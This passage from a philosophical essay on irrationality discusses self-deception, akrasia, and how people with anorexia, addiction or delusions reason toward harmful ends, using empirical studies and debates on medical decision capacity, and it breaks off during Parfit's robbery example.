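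Avoiding evidence causes a different problem, because people need accurate beliefs to choose means. Correia uses this point to argue against the idea that self-deception is a sensible trade of truth for comfort. Carlos gets some relief from anxiety, and perhaps some useful confidence, but he is less likely to practise and so more likely to fail. Overly optimistic cancer patients may not seek treatment when alarming symptoms return. Griffioen, in *The irrational project* (2010), imagines Parker, a neurologist specialising in Parkinson's disease who has begun to shuffle and have tremors. He attributes his symptoms to stress, avoids discussing them with his colleagues, and so misses the treatment he would have prescribed to anyone else.

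These people all have reasonable ends. Carlos wants to pass and Parker presumably wants to be well. Their false beliefs lead them to choose the wrong means, though the choice may look sensible to them. In Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013), a businesswoman ignores the signs that her company is failing and takes out a loan. Given what she believes, the loan is consistent with her end, but her belief is unjustified.

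Self-deception can also serve an end well. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that his old ship isn't seaworthy. Repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts and trusts Providence to look after the families on board. The ship sinks with everyone on it, and he collects the insurance. His false belief did him little harm because other people suffered the consequences, and it spared him the guilt that might have stopped him. If Mele is right that people are less biased when they would be harmed by their own mistakes, we should expect them to deceive themselves most easily when the harm will fall on someone else.

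### Acting against one's own judgement

The gambler on the bus has no false beliefs about roulette, and he still thinks he should have stayed at home. His fault is akrasia, acting against his own judgement. Philosophers sometimes call such cases "clear-eyed" to distinguish them from ones where the agent has persuaded himself otherwise or forgotten what he decided.

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone knowingly chooses what is worse. Most people say that someone can know what is best and do something else because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates gets them to agree that they judge pleasures bad only when they lead to greater pain or prevent greater pleasure. He argues that a person overcome by pleasure is then choosing a smaller amount of good over a larger one, which nobody would do knowingly. Pleasures look bigger when they are close, just as objects do, so the person must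 have misjudged their size. Even someone who rejects Socrates' assumption that goodness is pleasure may find his conclusion tempting. If a man says that staying at home would be better, all things considered, but freely goes out, we may doubt that he means it.

The twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion from the purpose of moral language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains, Hare thought that judgements about what one ought to do exist to guide conduct. If I sincerely accept that I ought to stay at home, I am telling myself to stay at home, and if I am able to obey that command but don't, I haven't sincerely accepted it. Apparent akrasia must therefore be something else, so either the gambler can't help himself, or by "I ought to stay at home" he means only that other people would say he should.

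J. L. Austin's ice cream example is a good reply to the view that people who act against their principles either can't stop themselves or don't really hold those principles. At a college dinner, ice cream is served with one portion per person, and Austin gives in to the temptation to take two. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't lose control and wolf it down. People often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". He could have stopped, and there is no reason to suppose that the principles weren't his own.

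Perhaps people who seem to act against their better judgement have briefly changed their minds. The psychologist George Ainslie found that the attraction of a reward rises steeply as it gets close, so someone who prefers on Tuesday to be sober the following Monday may prefer to drink by the time he walks into the bar. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, takes this explanation seriously, since we have only people's words and behaviour to go on. But he describes a divorce lawyer who knows that gossiping about a famous client would be unfair to her and could end his career. After resisting many times, the lawyer tells a salacious story about her at a party and regrets it at once. If he changed his mind, he dropped a well-founded judgement for reasons he knew were bad, then returned to it without learning anything new. This would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and it is a more complicated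 explanation of what he did.

#### How Davidson made room for it

Davidson was certain that akrasia occurs, but he also accepted two principles that seem to rule it out:

- If someone wants to do A more than B, and believes he is free to do either, then he will do A intentionally if he does either intentionally.
- If someone judges that it would be better to do A than B, then he wants to do A more than B.

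Davidson's principles together imply that nobody intentionally does B while judging that A would be better. To explain how akrasia is possible, he distinguished a conditional judgement, that A is better than B *given everything I have considered*, from an unconditional one, which just ranks one option above the other. His principles concern the unconditional judgement, while the akratic person acts against the conditional one.

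Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) illustrate this with a woman deciding whether to eat a cake. She judges that not eating it would be best given all the considerations, including her health, but that eating it would be best given only how delicious it is. She then concludes unconditionally, from the deliciousness alone, that eating it is best, and she eats it. She hasn't contradicted herself, just as someone can admit without contradiction that the evidence as a whole suggests rain, yet not conclude that it will rain. But she has violated what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best given all the available relevant reasons.

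Davidson's solution may rule out some cases that are possible. The lawyer seems able to think "I shouldn't tell this story", with no condition attached, even as he begins it. Michael Bratman and others therefore hold that people can act against unconditional judgements too. On Bratman's view, judging what is best and deciding what to do are separate steps, and someone can consistently take the first and not the second. This view gives up Davidson's principles as he stated them, but it still connects judgement to action, because people usually deliberate about what is best in order to settle what to do.

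### Coherent means, incoherent ends

Many philosophers think that rationality includes an *enkratic requirement*, to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. ("Enkratic" comes from the Greek for self-controlled, the opposite of akratic.) It is a coherence requirement, like the requirement to intend the means one believes necessary for one's ends, and one can state it in the same wide-scope way. Let J stand for "you believe that you ought to do it" and I for "you intend to do it":

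> O(J → I)

The gambler believes that he ought to stay at home. He also believes that he can gamble only if he decides now to withdraw some cash, because the machine at the casino is broken. If he keeps those beliefs, his options are:

| What he intends | Does he intend what he believes he ought to do? | Does he intend the means he believes necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| To gamble, and to withdraw cash | No | Yes |
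| To gamble, but not to withdraw cash | No | No |
| To stay at home | Yes | Yes, since he has no plan to gamble |

If a man withdraws cash to gamble while judging that he shouldn't gamble, his means fit his end, and the only incoherence is between his end and his judgement. Planning badly would add a second fault without making him more coherent overall. The same is true of a woman who poisons the office coffee while knowing that she should abandon her plan.

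This also separates him from the gambler who trusts roulette, who believes he ought to gamble, intends to, and takes the means. That gambler is fully coherent, and his fault lies in his belief about roulette. So an agent who knowingly pursues an irrational end is incoherent in a way that the ignorant agent is not. But the ignorant agent isn't necessarily more rational overall, since he may have ignored a great deal of evidence to stay coherent.

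The gambler on the bus could also become coherent by persuading himself that he ought to gamble after all. The requirement permits this, just as the instrumental requirement permitted the ruler to persuade himself that his rival was harmless, but it would be a bad solution for the same reason.

### Huckleberry Finn

The agent's judgement, which the discussion so far has assumed to be sound, can also be wrong. Tenenbaum describes a man with anorexic tendencies who resolves never to eat dessert. One evening he decides that he shouldn't be such a slave to the scales, and he eats one. Breaking that resolution seems sensible. If he had eaten the dessert while still believing that he ought not to, he would have been akratic, but he might have been acting on better reasons than his judgement reflected.

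Robert Audi and Nomy Arpaly have argued that akratic action can be rational. Audi's example is John, who believes in retribution and judges that he should keep his daughter at home on Saturday because she spent hours on the phone when she should have been studying. When the time comes, he sees how upset she will be and lets her off with a stern rebuke. He hasn't changed his mind, and he feels guilty. But he also wants to be a reasonable parent, and he knows the punishment would hurt her and make her rebel. Audi thinks these wider reasons make John's leniency rational even though his judgement left them out.

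Arpaly's best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy of about thirteen, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. He meets two armed slave hunters, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames his upbringing.

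On Arpaly's reading, Huck has spent weeks noticing things that show Jim to be a person like himself, though he has never consciously drawn that conclusion. He lies because of what he has noticed. Arpaly points out that people sometimes change their minds gradually, without deliberating, after long exposure to new evidence, and that we call the new belief rational. She sees no reason to treat actions differently. An action that responds to good reasons the agent has picked up can be rational even though he would reject it if he deliberated. Following a badly irrational judgement may be much worse than the inconsistency of ignoring it.

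Sullivan-Bissett, in *Irrationality*, suspects that this changes the subject. Akrasia is puzzling because someone can decide on one action while recognising that another would be better. If Huck's lie doesn't come from any deliberation, it is merely inconsistent with his judgement. That may be a reason to deny that he is akratic in the full sense, but Arpaly could concede this and still say that he acted rationally.

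Tenenbaum doubts that Huck ever judged, all things considered, that he should turn Jim in. Huck's musings suggest that he did, but his behaviour conflicts with them, and it isn't clear which should count for more. Twain can't settle the matter by writing that Huck thought so, because it may not make sense to attribute a settled judgement to someone who acts against it for good reasons. The lawyer's case is clearer because his judgement is stable and well founded, and Tenenbaum suggests that akrasia is easiest to recognise in people like him. If so, akrasia is hardest to establish in the cases that best suit Arpaly's argument.

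In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) objects to Arpaly's account of Huck's motives. Clarke thinks it at least as likely that when Huck lied to the slave hunters, he had only come to feel that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than most slaves. Late in the novel, slave-catchers have locked Jim in a cabin, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. Tom prefers to stage an escape like the ones in adventure novels, and Huck goes along with it. They fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with the result. He never doubts that slavery is acceptable, and when Jim gives up his chance of freedom to help the wounded Tom, Huck concludes that Jim is "white inside".

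Clarke's reading is persuasive, but it weakens Arpaly's claim that Huck deserves moral praise more than her claim about rationality. Clarke suggests that Huck was unwilling to see Jim sold to a harsh plantation far from his wife and children. That is also a good reason not to hand Jim over, and a better one than any Huck had for handing him over. Clarke accepts that praiseworthy akrasia is possible, but argues that we often can't tell which unconscious reason moved someone.

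Arpaly's argument is compatible with a wide-scope enkratic requirement. Huck is incoherent, and he could have become coherent by turning Jim in or by giving up his belief that he ought to. The second was clearly better, but until he did it, it was better for him to be incoherent than to obey his conscience. The same may be true of someone whose parents taught her that painting is a contemptible waste of life, and who paints every evening while believing that it is irrational, since judging an end irrational doesn't make it so.

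### Must an end seem good?

Even an akratic person usually sees something attractive in what he does. The cake is delicious, and gossip makes the lawyer entertaining company. Many philosophers, from Plato and Aristotle to Kant and Davidson, have held that people act only "under the guise of the good", meaning that they can pursue only what seems good to them in some way. On the strongest version of this view, people pursue only what seems *best*, which rules out akrasia. The weaker version allows akrasia, since a man can see some good in a second dessert while judging that it would be better to refuse it.

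The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defended a version of the weaker claim in *Intention* (1957). Suppose a man says that he wants a saucer of mud, and when we ask what for, he says that he just wants it. Anscombe thought that we wouldn't understand him until he told us what was desirable about it. He might say that he enjoys the smell, or that the mud reminds him of a river he once lived by. He could be wrong that the mud was worth having, as long as he could say what he saw in it. Quinn's man who turns on radios for no reason is puzzling in the same way.

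If Anscombe is right, self-aware irrationality has a limit. The gambler can pursue gambling as an end while thinking it is a terrible idea, but not while thinking there is nothing at all to be said for it, not even the excitement.

The malicious, the perverse and the self-destructive, all mentioned in Chislenko's *Intention and Normative Belief* (2016), seem to go beyond that limit. A man who hates himself may ruin his own wedding *because* it would have made him happy. Defenders can answer that he sees some good in ruining it, perhaps that it gives him what he thinks he deserves. Anscombe similarly said that Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who takes evil as his good, can see it as good that his will remains unconquered. David Velleman replied that this makes Satan far too nice, since he is then pursuing the good and is only mistaken about where to find it.

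Velleman has a point, because we can nearly always invent some good that a self-destructive person might have seen, but that doesn't show that he saw it. And if being drawn to something counts as its seeming good, then the claim that people pursue only what seems good is true of everyone who wants anything, and we learn very little from it. Anscombe's example shows that we struggle to *understand* an end until we know what someone sees in it, but not that nobody could have an end that we can't understand. Depression raises a related problem. Tenenbaum describes a man who knows that he can go to work and help support his family, which he thinks he ought to do, but who stays in bed without thinking that anything else is equally valuable. Philosophers call this *accidie*. It shows that a person may see the good in something and not be moved by it at all. It doesn't refute the claim that people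 pursue only what seems good, because the man may not be pursuing anything.

### Comparing the two kinds

The self-aware agent can usually **plan** better. The gambler on the bus knows the odds, knows how much he tends to lose, and can bring only what he can spare. The man who trusts roulette may borrow against his house. An agent who knows that her end is irrational may hesitate, though, or work against herself, as when a smoker throws away the cigarettes she will go out to replace an hour later. Self-deception can remove that conflict. Clifford's shipowner sent his ship off with an easy mind, and some psychologists argue that inflated confidence helps people to attempt and achieve things they would otherwise have avoided. (Ahab knows that his object is mad, and it hardly slows him down.)

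It is less obvious which agent is more open to **correction**. Arguing with the akratic gambler is mostly useless because he already agrees. He needs help doing what he thinks he should, and he can ask for it. The self-deceived person doesn't know that she needs help, and she may be just as biased about any evidence that she does. Baghramian and Nicholson note that self-deception is by definition impossible to diagnose in oneself. But if someone does convince her, there may be little else to correct. Allison wants her daughter to do well, so once she accepts that the girl is struggling, she will probably arrange some help. A person with a hidden motive may be harder to correct. If the woman who works every weekend runs out of accounts to do, she may find another reason to go in, such as reorganising the office.

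An akratic person can't escape responsibility by pleading ignorance, though he may be able to plead addiction. If Davidson is right, self-deceivers can't easily plead ignorance either, because they intentionally brought about their own ignorance. Mele's account makes this harder to decide. Neil Levy argues that people rarely know when a bias is at work and so usually can't be expected to control it. Annette Barnes replies that people can sometimes resist their biases with effort, and that we can fairly criticise them for lacking the courage to try. She describes a mother who can't bear to think that her husband is abusing their daughter and so believes that he isn't. Most people would blame her, and Elizabeth Linehan's principle explains why. Linehan holds that the duty to examine a belief grows with the harm that acting on it might do to others. By that standard, the shipowner is far more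 culpable than Josh with his chocolate, and may be more culpable than many people who knowingly do something foolish that harms only themselves.

Finally, when the conscious and hidden goals conflict, which is the agent's own? Suppose a man loses his family through drinking and says he wants to stop. The blog post *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* compares two theories about him. On the "naive" theory, he really wants to stop, but something unconscious keeps taking over his actions. On the "cynical" theory, which the economist Bryan Caplan has defended, he really prefers drinking and says otherwise because people are kinder to a drunk who repents. The post argues that if he sincerely believes what he says, the two theories describe the same facts and differ only about which preference to call real.

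In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, Sebo considers someone who values his career more at work and his family more at home. In the morning he may think that he, as a whole person, has most reason to leave at nine, but that the part of him now in control has most reason to stay until ten. If he stays, he acts on one of his own judgements and against another that covers more of his life. Sebo argues that this is akrasia, and that it isn't always irrational or blameworthy.

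Whether we call someone instrumentally rational depends partly on which of their goals we consider. The woman's weekends at the office at least partly fulfil her wish to avoid her husband, but they frustrate her wish to do what is best for her children, who would rather have her at home. We don't have to call either wish the real one. Her hidden wish better predicts what she will do next Saturday, while her conscious wish gives her a standard she accepts and can use to criticise herself.

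The post sides with the conscious mind because it can be rational and take account of morality. That is a fair reason to side with the drinker who wants to stop, but a poor one to side with Huck's conscience, because his conscious mind had absorbed the morality of a slave-owning town.

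## How well do people reason toward ends that harm them?

Ahab is fictional, but psychologists have tested the reasoning of real people with anorexia nervosa, addictions and delusions, who also do things that badly harm them. If skill in choosing means is separate from the soundness of ends, these people should do about as well as others on tasks unrelated to food, drugs or their delusions.

Healthy people often reason poorly. Sullivan-Bissett reports that over 90% of people fail the Wason selection task, in which they must choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if a, then b". But 75% of one group of students passed a version about the legal drinking age. A person's reasoning is therefore best compared with that of healthy people doing the same task, and good reasoning about one subject may not extend to another.

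### Patience in anorexia

People with anorexia nervosa persistently restrict what they eat, intensely fear gaining weight and see their own bodies inaccurately. Few psychiatric conditions have a higher death rate. Going hungry today in order to be thinner next month looks like extraordinary patience, and psychologists have tried to measure it with delay discounting tasks, which show how quickly a reward loses value for someone as the wait for it gets longer. A common formula is:

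> V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is a sum of money, D is the delay in days, V is what the delayed sum is worth to the person now, and k is the person's discount rate. Suppose someone can have $20 now or $30 in a week. If her k is 0.05, the $30 is worth about $22 to her now, so she waits. If her k is 0.1, the $30 is worth less than $18 to her now, so she takes the $20.

*Altered value-based decision-making in anorexia nervosa* (Brown, Nuñez and Wierenga, 2024) reviewed 77 studies, many of them small. Ten compared how much currently ill patients and healthy people discounted delayed rewards. Five found that the patients discounted less, and five found no difference. Anorexia's two subtypes may partly explain the split, since three studies found that the extra patience came mainly from patients of the restricting type, who don't regularly binge or purge. Age may matter too, since the patients' average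 age was about 16 in four of the five studies that found no difference.

These tasks usually involve choices on paper, with no actual waiting. Bernardoni, King and colleagues (2026), in *Intact delay discounting but more optimal reward‐based decisions in anorexia nervosa*, made the wait real by turning the task into a game. They tested 80 severely underweight female patients and 80 healthy girls and women of the same ages, 16 on average. Players sent a figure across a grid to collect either a small coin nearby or a larger one further away, waited while it walked, and kept the money. Each round lasted eight minutes, so a longer walk left less time to collect other coins, and one choice always paid more per second. For example, a 2-cent coin two squares away paid 0.77 cents a second, while a 5-cent coin six squares away paid 0.64.

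The patients discounted no less than the healthy players. Most had the restricting type, so subtype doesn't explain this result, though their age might. Bernardoni and colleagues could also have missed a small difference. An earlier meta-analysis had found an average difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, and they calculate that they had only a 60% chance of detecting one that size.

The patients made the better-paying choice more often than the others. They took the near coin more often when it paid more, and did no worse when the far coin paid more. But they weren't better at telling which coin paid more. Bernardoni and colleagues suggest that they simply worked harder, since collecting near coins means making more decisions. The game gave no evidence that severely ill patients are worse at pursuing an ordinary goal.

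Other tasks give a less flattering picture. Brown and colleagues report these results for patients who were currently ill:

| Task | Patients compared with healthy people |
|---|---|
| Draw cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money overall | Worse in most studies of adults; mixed results in adolescents |
| Inflate a balloon for money, which is lost if the balloon bursts | Fewer risks |
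| Work out which of two jars a series of beads is coming from | No hastier, in three studies |
| Learn which of two symbols pays more, and notice when this changes | No difference in choices, in three studies of adults or mixed ages |

The card game is the clearest sign of damage, because patients who do badly at it miss out on money they presumably want. In four of five studies, people who had recovered did as well as healthy people. One of those studies tested patients again after a year and found that the fully recovered had improved, while the rest still did badly. So the illness probably impairs this kind of learning. Low weight alone doesn't seem to explain the impairment, since patients who had regained weight showed little improvement, though only three studies looked at them.

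One experiment with the balloon task also used a picture of a woman's body that grew or shrank. Patients were generally cautious, but they took more risks when the body was shrinking than when a balloon was. Expected utility theory would predict this if they valued a smaller body highly, although only a picture was at stake. Patients' food choices are also systematic. They choose high-fat foods less often than healthy people do, and their choices follow their own ratings of taste and healthiness and correlate with how much they eat at lunch the next day.

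### What patients say

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart, who work on psychiatry and medical ethics, have interviewed patients with anorexia about food and dying, subjects that money games can't address. In an early study of ten patients aged thirteen to twenty-one, they also used a standard test of competence to decide about treatment. Patients could pass the test, showing that they understood their illness and could reason about the options, and still give thinness enormous weight. For some people with anorexia, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, being thin matters more than life.

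This sounds like Ahab's sane means and mad object. The comparison fits a hypothesis that Charland developed with Hope, Tan and Stewart and describes in *Anorexia Nervosa as a Passion*. They propose that anorexia is a passion, meaning a lasting emotional condition that centres on a fixed idea and organises a person's life around a goal. A passion in this sense, which is narrower than Hume's, can take over a person's other concerns.

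A larger set of interviews suggests that people with anorexia don't always reason well about means either. Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013) interviewed patients aged fifteen to twenty-six in detail and concluded, in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, that anorexia can severely compromise autonomy, especially around eating and weight. Some patients had trouble acting on their decisions. Anxiety could dominate their beliefs, so that the reasons they gave for a decision weren't what had led them to it. Many had severe inner conflicts, and their preferences and beliefs kept shifting, which made it hard to say which were really their own.

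A patient with anorexia who decides to eat and then can't is failing, at least at that moment, to carry out her own decision, not efficiently pursuing thinness. Patients may also have other ends that anorexia frustrates. *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* describes interviews with eight patients. All eight saw the illness as an expression of their principles, but seven also described it as sabotaging things they valued. At least some of these patients may therefore be failing by their own standards, and even a strict instrumentalist can criticise that failure.

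### Pathological values

When a patient with anorexia refuses food and may die, doctors have to decide whether she has the capacity to refuse. In the United States, the usual test is whether she can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to her, reason with it and communicate a choice. The test in England and Wales is similar. She must be able to understand the information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Under both tests, an unwise choice is not supposed to be enough on its own to show that a patient lacks capacity.

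Tan and her colleagues suggested that doctors may also need to consider "pathological values", meaning values that come from a mental disorder. If anorexia has made a woman value thinness above her life, she might reason well from that value and still not be competent to refuse food. The philosopher Demian Whiting objected that capacity shouldn't require the absence of pathological values. Tan, Stewart and Hope replied, in *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept*, that they had aimed to provide evidence for a discussion of what capacity is and when doctors should override a refusal.

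For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010), Tan, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently had it. All of them thought that doctors should treat a patient against her will if her life was in danger. Many had resisted treatment and were later grateful for it. One said that when ill, "you do get to the point where you don't know what's right for you". Several thought that a patient's willingness to risk death usually came from the disorder and wasn't her real or settled view.

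The agreement is striking, but most of the women were in treatment, so people who had rejected it for good had little chance to take part. Only two had ever been under a formal compulsory treatment order. Their change of mind also does not show that the earlier desire would have failed Brandt's test, which is whether a desire would survive vivid attention to the facts. The women had received food and therapy as well as information, and food or therapy might change what a person wants without correcting any mistake.

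Counting pathological values against capacity is open to two serious objections. The first is that the reasoning can become circular. A doctor might conclude that a woman can't decide about food because she has anorexia, and then treat her refusal as a symptom, whatever she says in its defence. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes this criticism and the complaint that assessors disregard patients' own reasoning.

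It is also hard to say why a value's origin should discredit it. Suppose a man's depression leaves him with a lasting concern for lonely people, and he gives up a good salary to run a telephone helpline. His concern came from a mental disorder, but nobody would call him incompetent to change jobs. Doctors let a competent Jehovah's Witness refuse a blood transfusion even when she will die without it, so the risk of death alone doesn't seem to set the anorexic patient's value apart. A doctor who treats the two refusals differently needs another reason, perhaps that thinness isn't worth dying for or that the anorexic patient doesn't really endorse her end. The first of these is a judgement about what is worth pursuing, which capacity tests are supposed to avoid.

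In *The ability to value*, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) ask whether a patient *can* value things, not whether her values are good. They argue that a capable patient has values, has access to them, can reason with them about what to do, and can act on her conclusion. Someone who wants treatment but is so afraid of needles that she loses sight of everything else may lack access to her values. To count as incapacity, the impairment must be substantial, and doctors must be able to explain it by some dysfunction of the mind or brain, which protects people whose values are merely unusual.

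This proposal deals well with the patients Hope and colleagues describe, whose anxiety or inner conflict interferes with their decisions. Its implications are less clear for a patient who calmly and consistently values thinness above her life. She appears to have all four abilities. Harcarik and colleagues also discuss a proposal from the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins, under which this patient would more easily count as lacking capacity. Hawkins proposes that a person can lack capacity if she has a condition known to make serious mistakes about her own good more likely, and there is good evidence that she is making one. But this openly lets other people judge her ends.

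Doctors also disagree in practice about whether patients with anorexia have the capacity to make appropriate decisions. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, gave a case description to 223 physicians who treat eating disorders. In Japan 23% thought that patients with anorexia lacked this capacity, compared with 32% in Britain and 35% in the United States. Those physicians gave more weight to pathological values. Elzakkers and colleagues studied 70 women who had been ill for almost nine years on average. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites these figures against the claim that no patient with anorexia can make such decisions.

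Critics of that position reply that patients often recite the risks of starvation without applying them to themselves, as *First, do no harm* argues. If so, they fail an ordinary part of the capacity test, and doctors needn't mention pathological values. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) discusses a patient called Pam, who argued her case so eloquently in court that an observer was surprised anyone doubted her capacity. The reply was that anorexia can severely affect thinking about food and weight while leaving thinking about other things, such as money, relatively intact. That fits the interviews better than the idea that only the end is disordered. A patient can be articulate, plan well and do well in a coin game, yet reason badly about the starvation that is killing her.

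### Paying people not to take drugs

English judges have often treated the problem as one of control. *Problems of Control* describes a case in which the court held that a girl with anorexia had an "addictive illness" that created "a compulsion to refuse treatment". The comparison depends on addiction being a compulsion, which is disputed.

On the compulsion view, people with addictions take drugs because they have lost control over their desire for them, whatever they think of the consequences. On the choice view, they take drugs because they prefer them to the alternatives they have at the time, and they will stop if the alternatives become attractive enough. One way to compare the two views is to offer people a reward for stopping.

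*Contingency Management* describes programmes in which patients give urine samples several times a week and receive a reward, such as money or a shopping voucher, for each sample that shows no drug use. The vouchers often grow in value the longer the patient stays off drugs. A sample that shows drug use earns nothing and may reduce the value of later vouchers.

The rewards need not be large. A 2021 meta-analysis, *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, covered 74 studies with 10,444 adults. In 22 of the studies, researchers rewarded patients, nearly all on methadone, for staying off stimulants such as cocaine. The maximum reward averaged about $14.51 a day, and programmes lasted about 17 weeks. Eighteen of the 22 studies found a significant increase in abstinence. Across the studies with enough data to combine, also 18, the benefit was 0.70 standard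 deviations, so the average patient in a programme did better than roughly three-quarters of the comparison group. The benefit varied a lot between studies.

If taking cocaine were like having an epileptic seizure, the payments wouldn't have worked, because nobody can stop a seizure for $14.51. This evidence counts strongly against the crudest version of the compulsion view. But a desire can be compulsive even if enough money would get someone to resist it. Someone with a phobia of heights might cross a high bridge for enough money and still have the phobia. The results are also averages, and some patients kept using drugs despite the rewards.

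Relapse after payments end is consistent with both the choice view and the compulsion view. *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction* includes a trial with only 14 patients, in which those who could earn rewards averaged 8.4 weeks of continuous abstinence, compared with one week for the others. Five relapsed after the rewards stopped, mostly within a week. A defender of the choice view would expect this because the reason to abstain was gone, while a defender of the compulsion view can say that the payments had held back a desire that was there all along.

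Discounting may explain why a small voucher succeeds where the prospect of losing a job or a marriage has failed. If a man's k is 0.25, then $1,000 in a year is worth about $11 to him today, which is less than a voucher for $14.51. Bernardoni and colleagues note that studies reliably find steep discounting in addiction. A man like this may be choosing well, given how little he now cares about next year, though value-based and desire-based theorists will disagree about whether he has made any mistake. Parfit's smoker, who doesn't care about her more distant future at all, is an extreme version of him.

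But addiction does seem to damage the choice of means too. In a version of the coin game, people with heroin addiction were more drawn to the nearer coin, which might be just a preference. They were also worse at picking the coin that paid more per second, which is a failure to get what they were playing for. The study had only 25 people in each group, and we can't tell from it whether the drug caused the difference. Patients with anorexia did slightly better than healthy people in a similar game, so pursuing a harmful end doesn't by itself make someone worse at pursuing it.

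Many people with addictions also think they should stop, which makes their drug use akratic. Harcarik and colleagues treat this as an impairment in acting on one's values, because the person may reason correctly that he shouldn't use the drug and then give in to an impulse. They add that most people with addictions still count as competent to make their own decisions. That seems right, since a person who changes his behavior for a voucher is weighing his options, even if he weighs them badly.

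### Acting on a delusion

Delusion is a less direct test of whether people can reason well toward a bad end, because a deluded person's end is often sensible. Sullivan-Bissett describes Glen, who believes an impostor has replaced his daughter. If he asked the police to look for her, he would be pursuing something any father would want, and the fault would be in his belief. He is less like Ahab than like Parfit's hotel guest, who jumps into a canal because he wrongly believes the building is on fire.

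People often act on their delusions. *Understanding and Managing Cognitive Distortions in Individuals With Schizophrenia* reports that 60.71% of participants had done so, and cites figures of 60% from a British study and 66.2% from another. Some people move to a different city, give up their studies or cut off their families. Such steps could make sense to someone who believed, for example, that his relatives were plotting against him.

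Others don't act as their delusions would suggest. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* discusses a woman who claims to be the queen but doesn't behave like royalty, and a man who says that the nurses want to poison him but eats the food they bring. Psychiatrists and philosophers call this "double bookkeeping". If the man really believes that the food is poisoned and wants to live, eating it is an instrumental failure. But perhaps he doesn't quite believe it. Some philosophers argue that delusions aren't beliefs, because they don't guide action as beliefs do. This is implausible as a general claim, since many people act on their delusions, but it may be true of some delusions. If it is true of this man's, he is reasoning sensibly from what he actually believes when he eats the food.

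#### Two jars of beads

To find out whether people with delusions reason badly about other things, psychologists often use the beads task. One jar contains 85 black beads and 15 red ones, and another contains the reverse. The experimenter secretly picks one jar and shows beads from it one at a time, and the participant says when she is certain which jar it is. *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis* explains that researchers count a decision after one or two beads as "jumping to conclusions".

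The label is a little harsh. If the two jars are equally likely at the start, one black bead makes it 85% likely that the jar is the mostly black one. After a second black bead the probability is:

> 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

Someone who decides at that point will usually be right. She is hasty only because she was told to be certain and loses nothing by waiting.

People with psychosis tend to decide sooner. *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* counts more than 50 studies of this bias, and most found it. A meta-analysis summarised in *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* found that people with delusions asked for fewer beads before deciding than people who had psychosis without delusions, which suggests that the bias is linked to delusions in particular. Patients with anorexia did not show the bias, although they too pursue a dangerous end.

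Later results make the link between jumping to conclusions and delusions look weaker. So and Kwok (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, found that 28 patients with delusions were hastier than healthy people, but that healthy people prone to odd beliefs were no hastier than other healthy people. In a much larger study, *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders*, 53% of 300 patients jumped to conclusions on a version of the task with fish, compared with 41% of 51 healthy people. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study had so few healthy participants that it could have missed a real one. More tellingly, haste among the patients was not significantly related to how firmly they held their delusions.

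Other faults may matter more. *Jumping to Conclusions Is Associated with Paranoia but Not General Suspiciousness* cites studies in which people with delusions were too confident in their wrong answers and gave too little weight to evidence against what they already thought. Such habits could help keep a delusion going and would also make it harder to notice that an ordinary plan was failing.

Even so, many people with psychosis still respond to incentives in an ordinary way. *Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Contingency Management* (Destoop, Docx et al., 2021) combined five trials with 892 patients who had both a psychotic disorder and a drug or alcohol problem. Those who could earn rewards for abstinence reported fewer days of use afterwards. The estimate is imprecise and relies on self-reports, but it suggests that people with a psychotic disorder can still change their behavior to earn a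 reward.

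## Can it be rational to make oneself irrational?

Being irrational can sometimes serve a person's ends. A man who flies into a rage over small debts may find that people repay him promptly, even though each rage does him more harm than losing the money would. It may therefore be rational for someone to become irrational, but it is less clear whether the things he does afterwards are rational too.

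### The robbery

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case he names after Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber breaks into a house and hears the father calling the police, who can't arrive for at least fifteen minutes. The robber orders the father to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to start shooting the children, one by one, unless he has the gold within five minutes.

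Giving in is dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family once he has the gold, to stop them giving the police the make and number of his car. Refusing is dangerous too, because he may kill one child to show that he is serious. So the father drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks for more. No threat can now make him open the safe. The robber also has less reason to kill a man who seems incapable of noting down a number plate, so the robber can only run.

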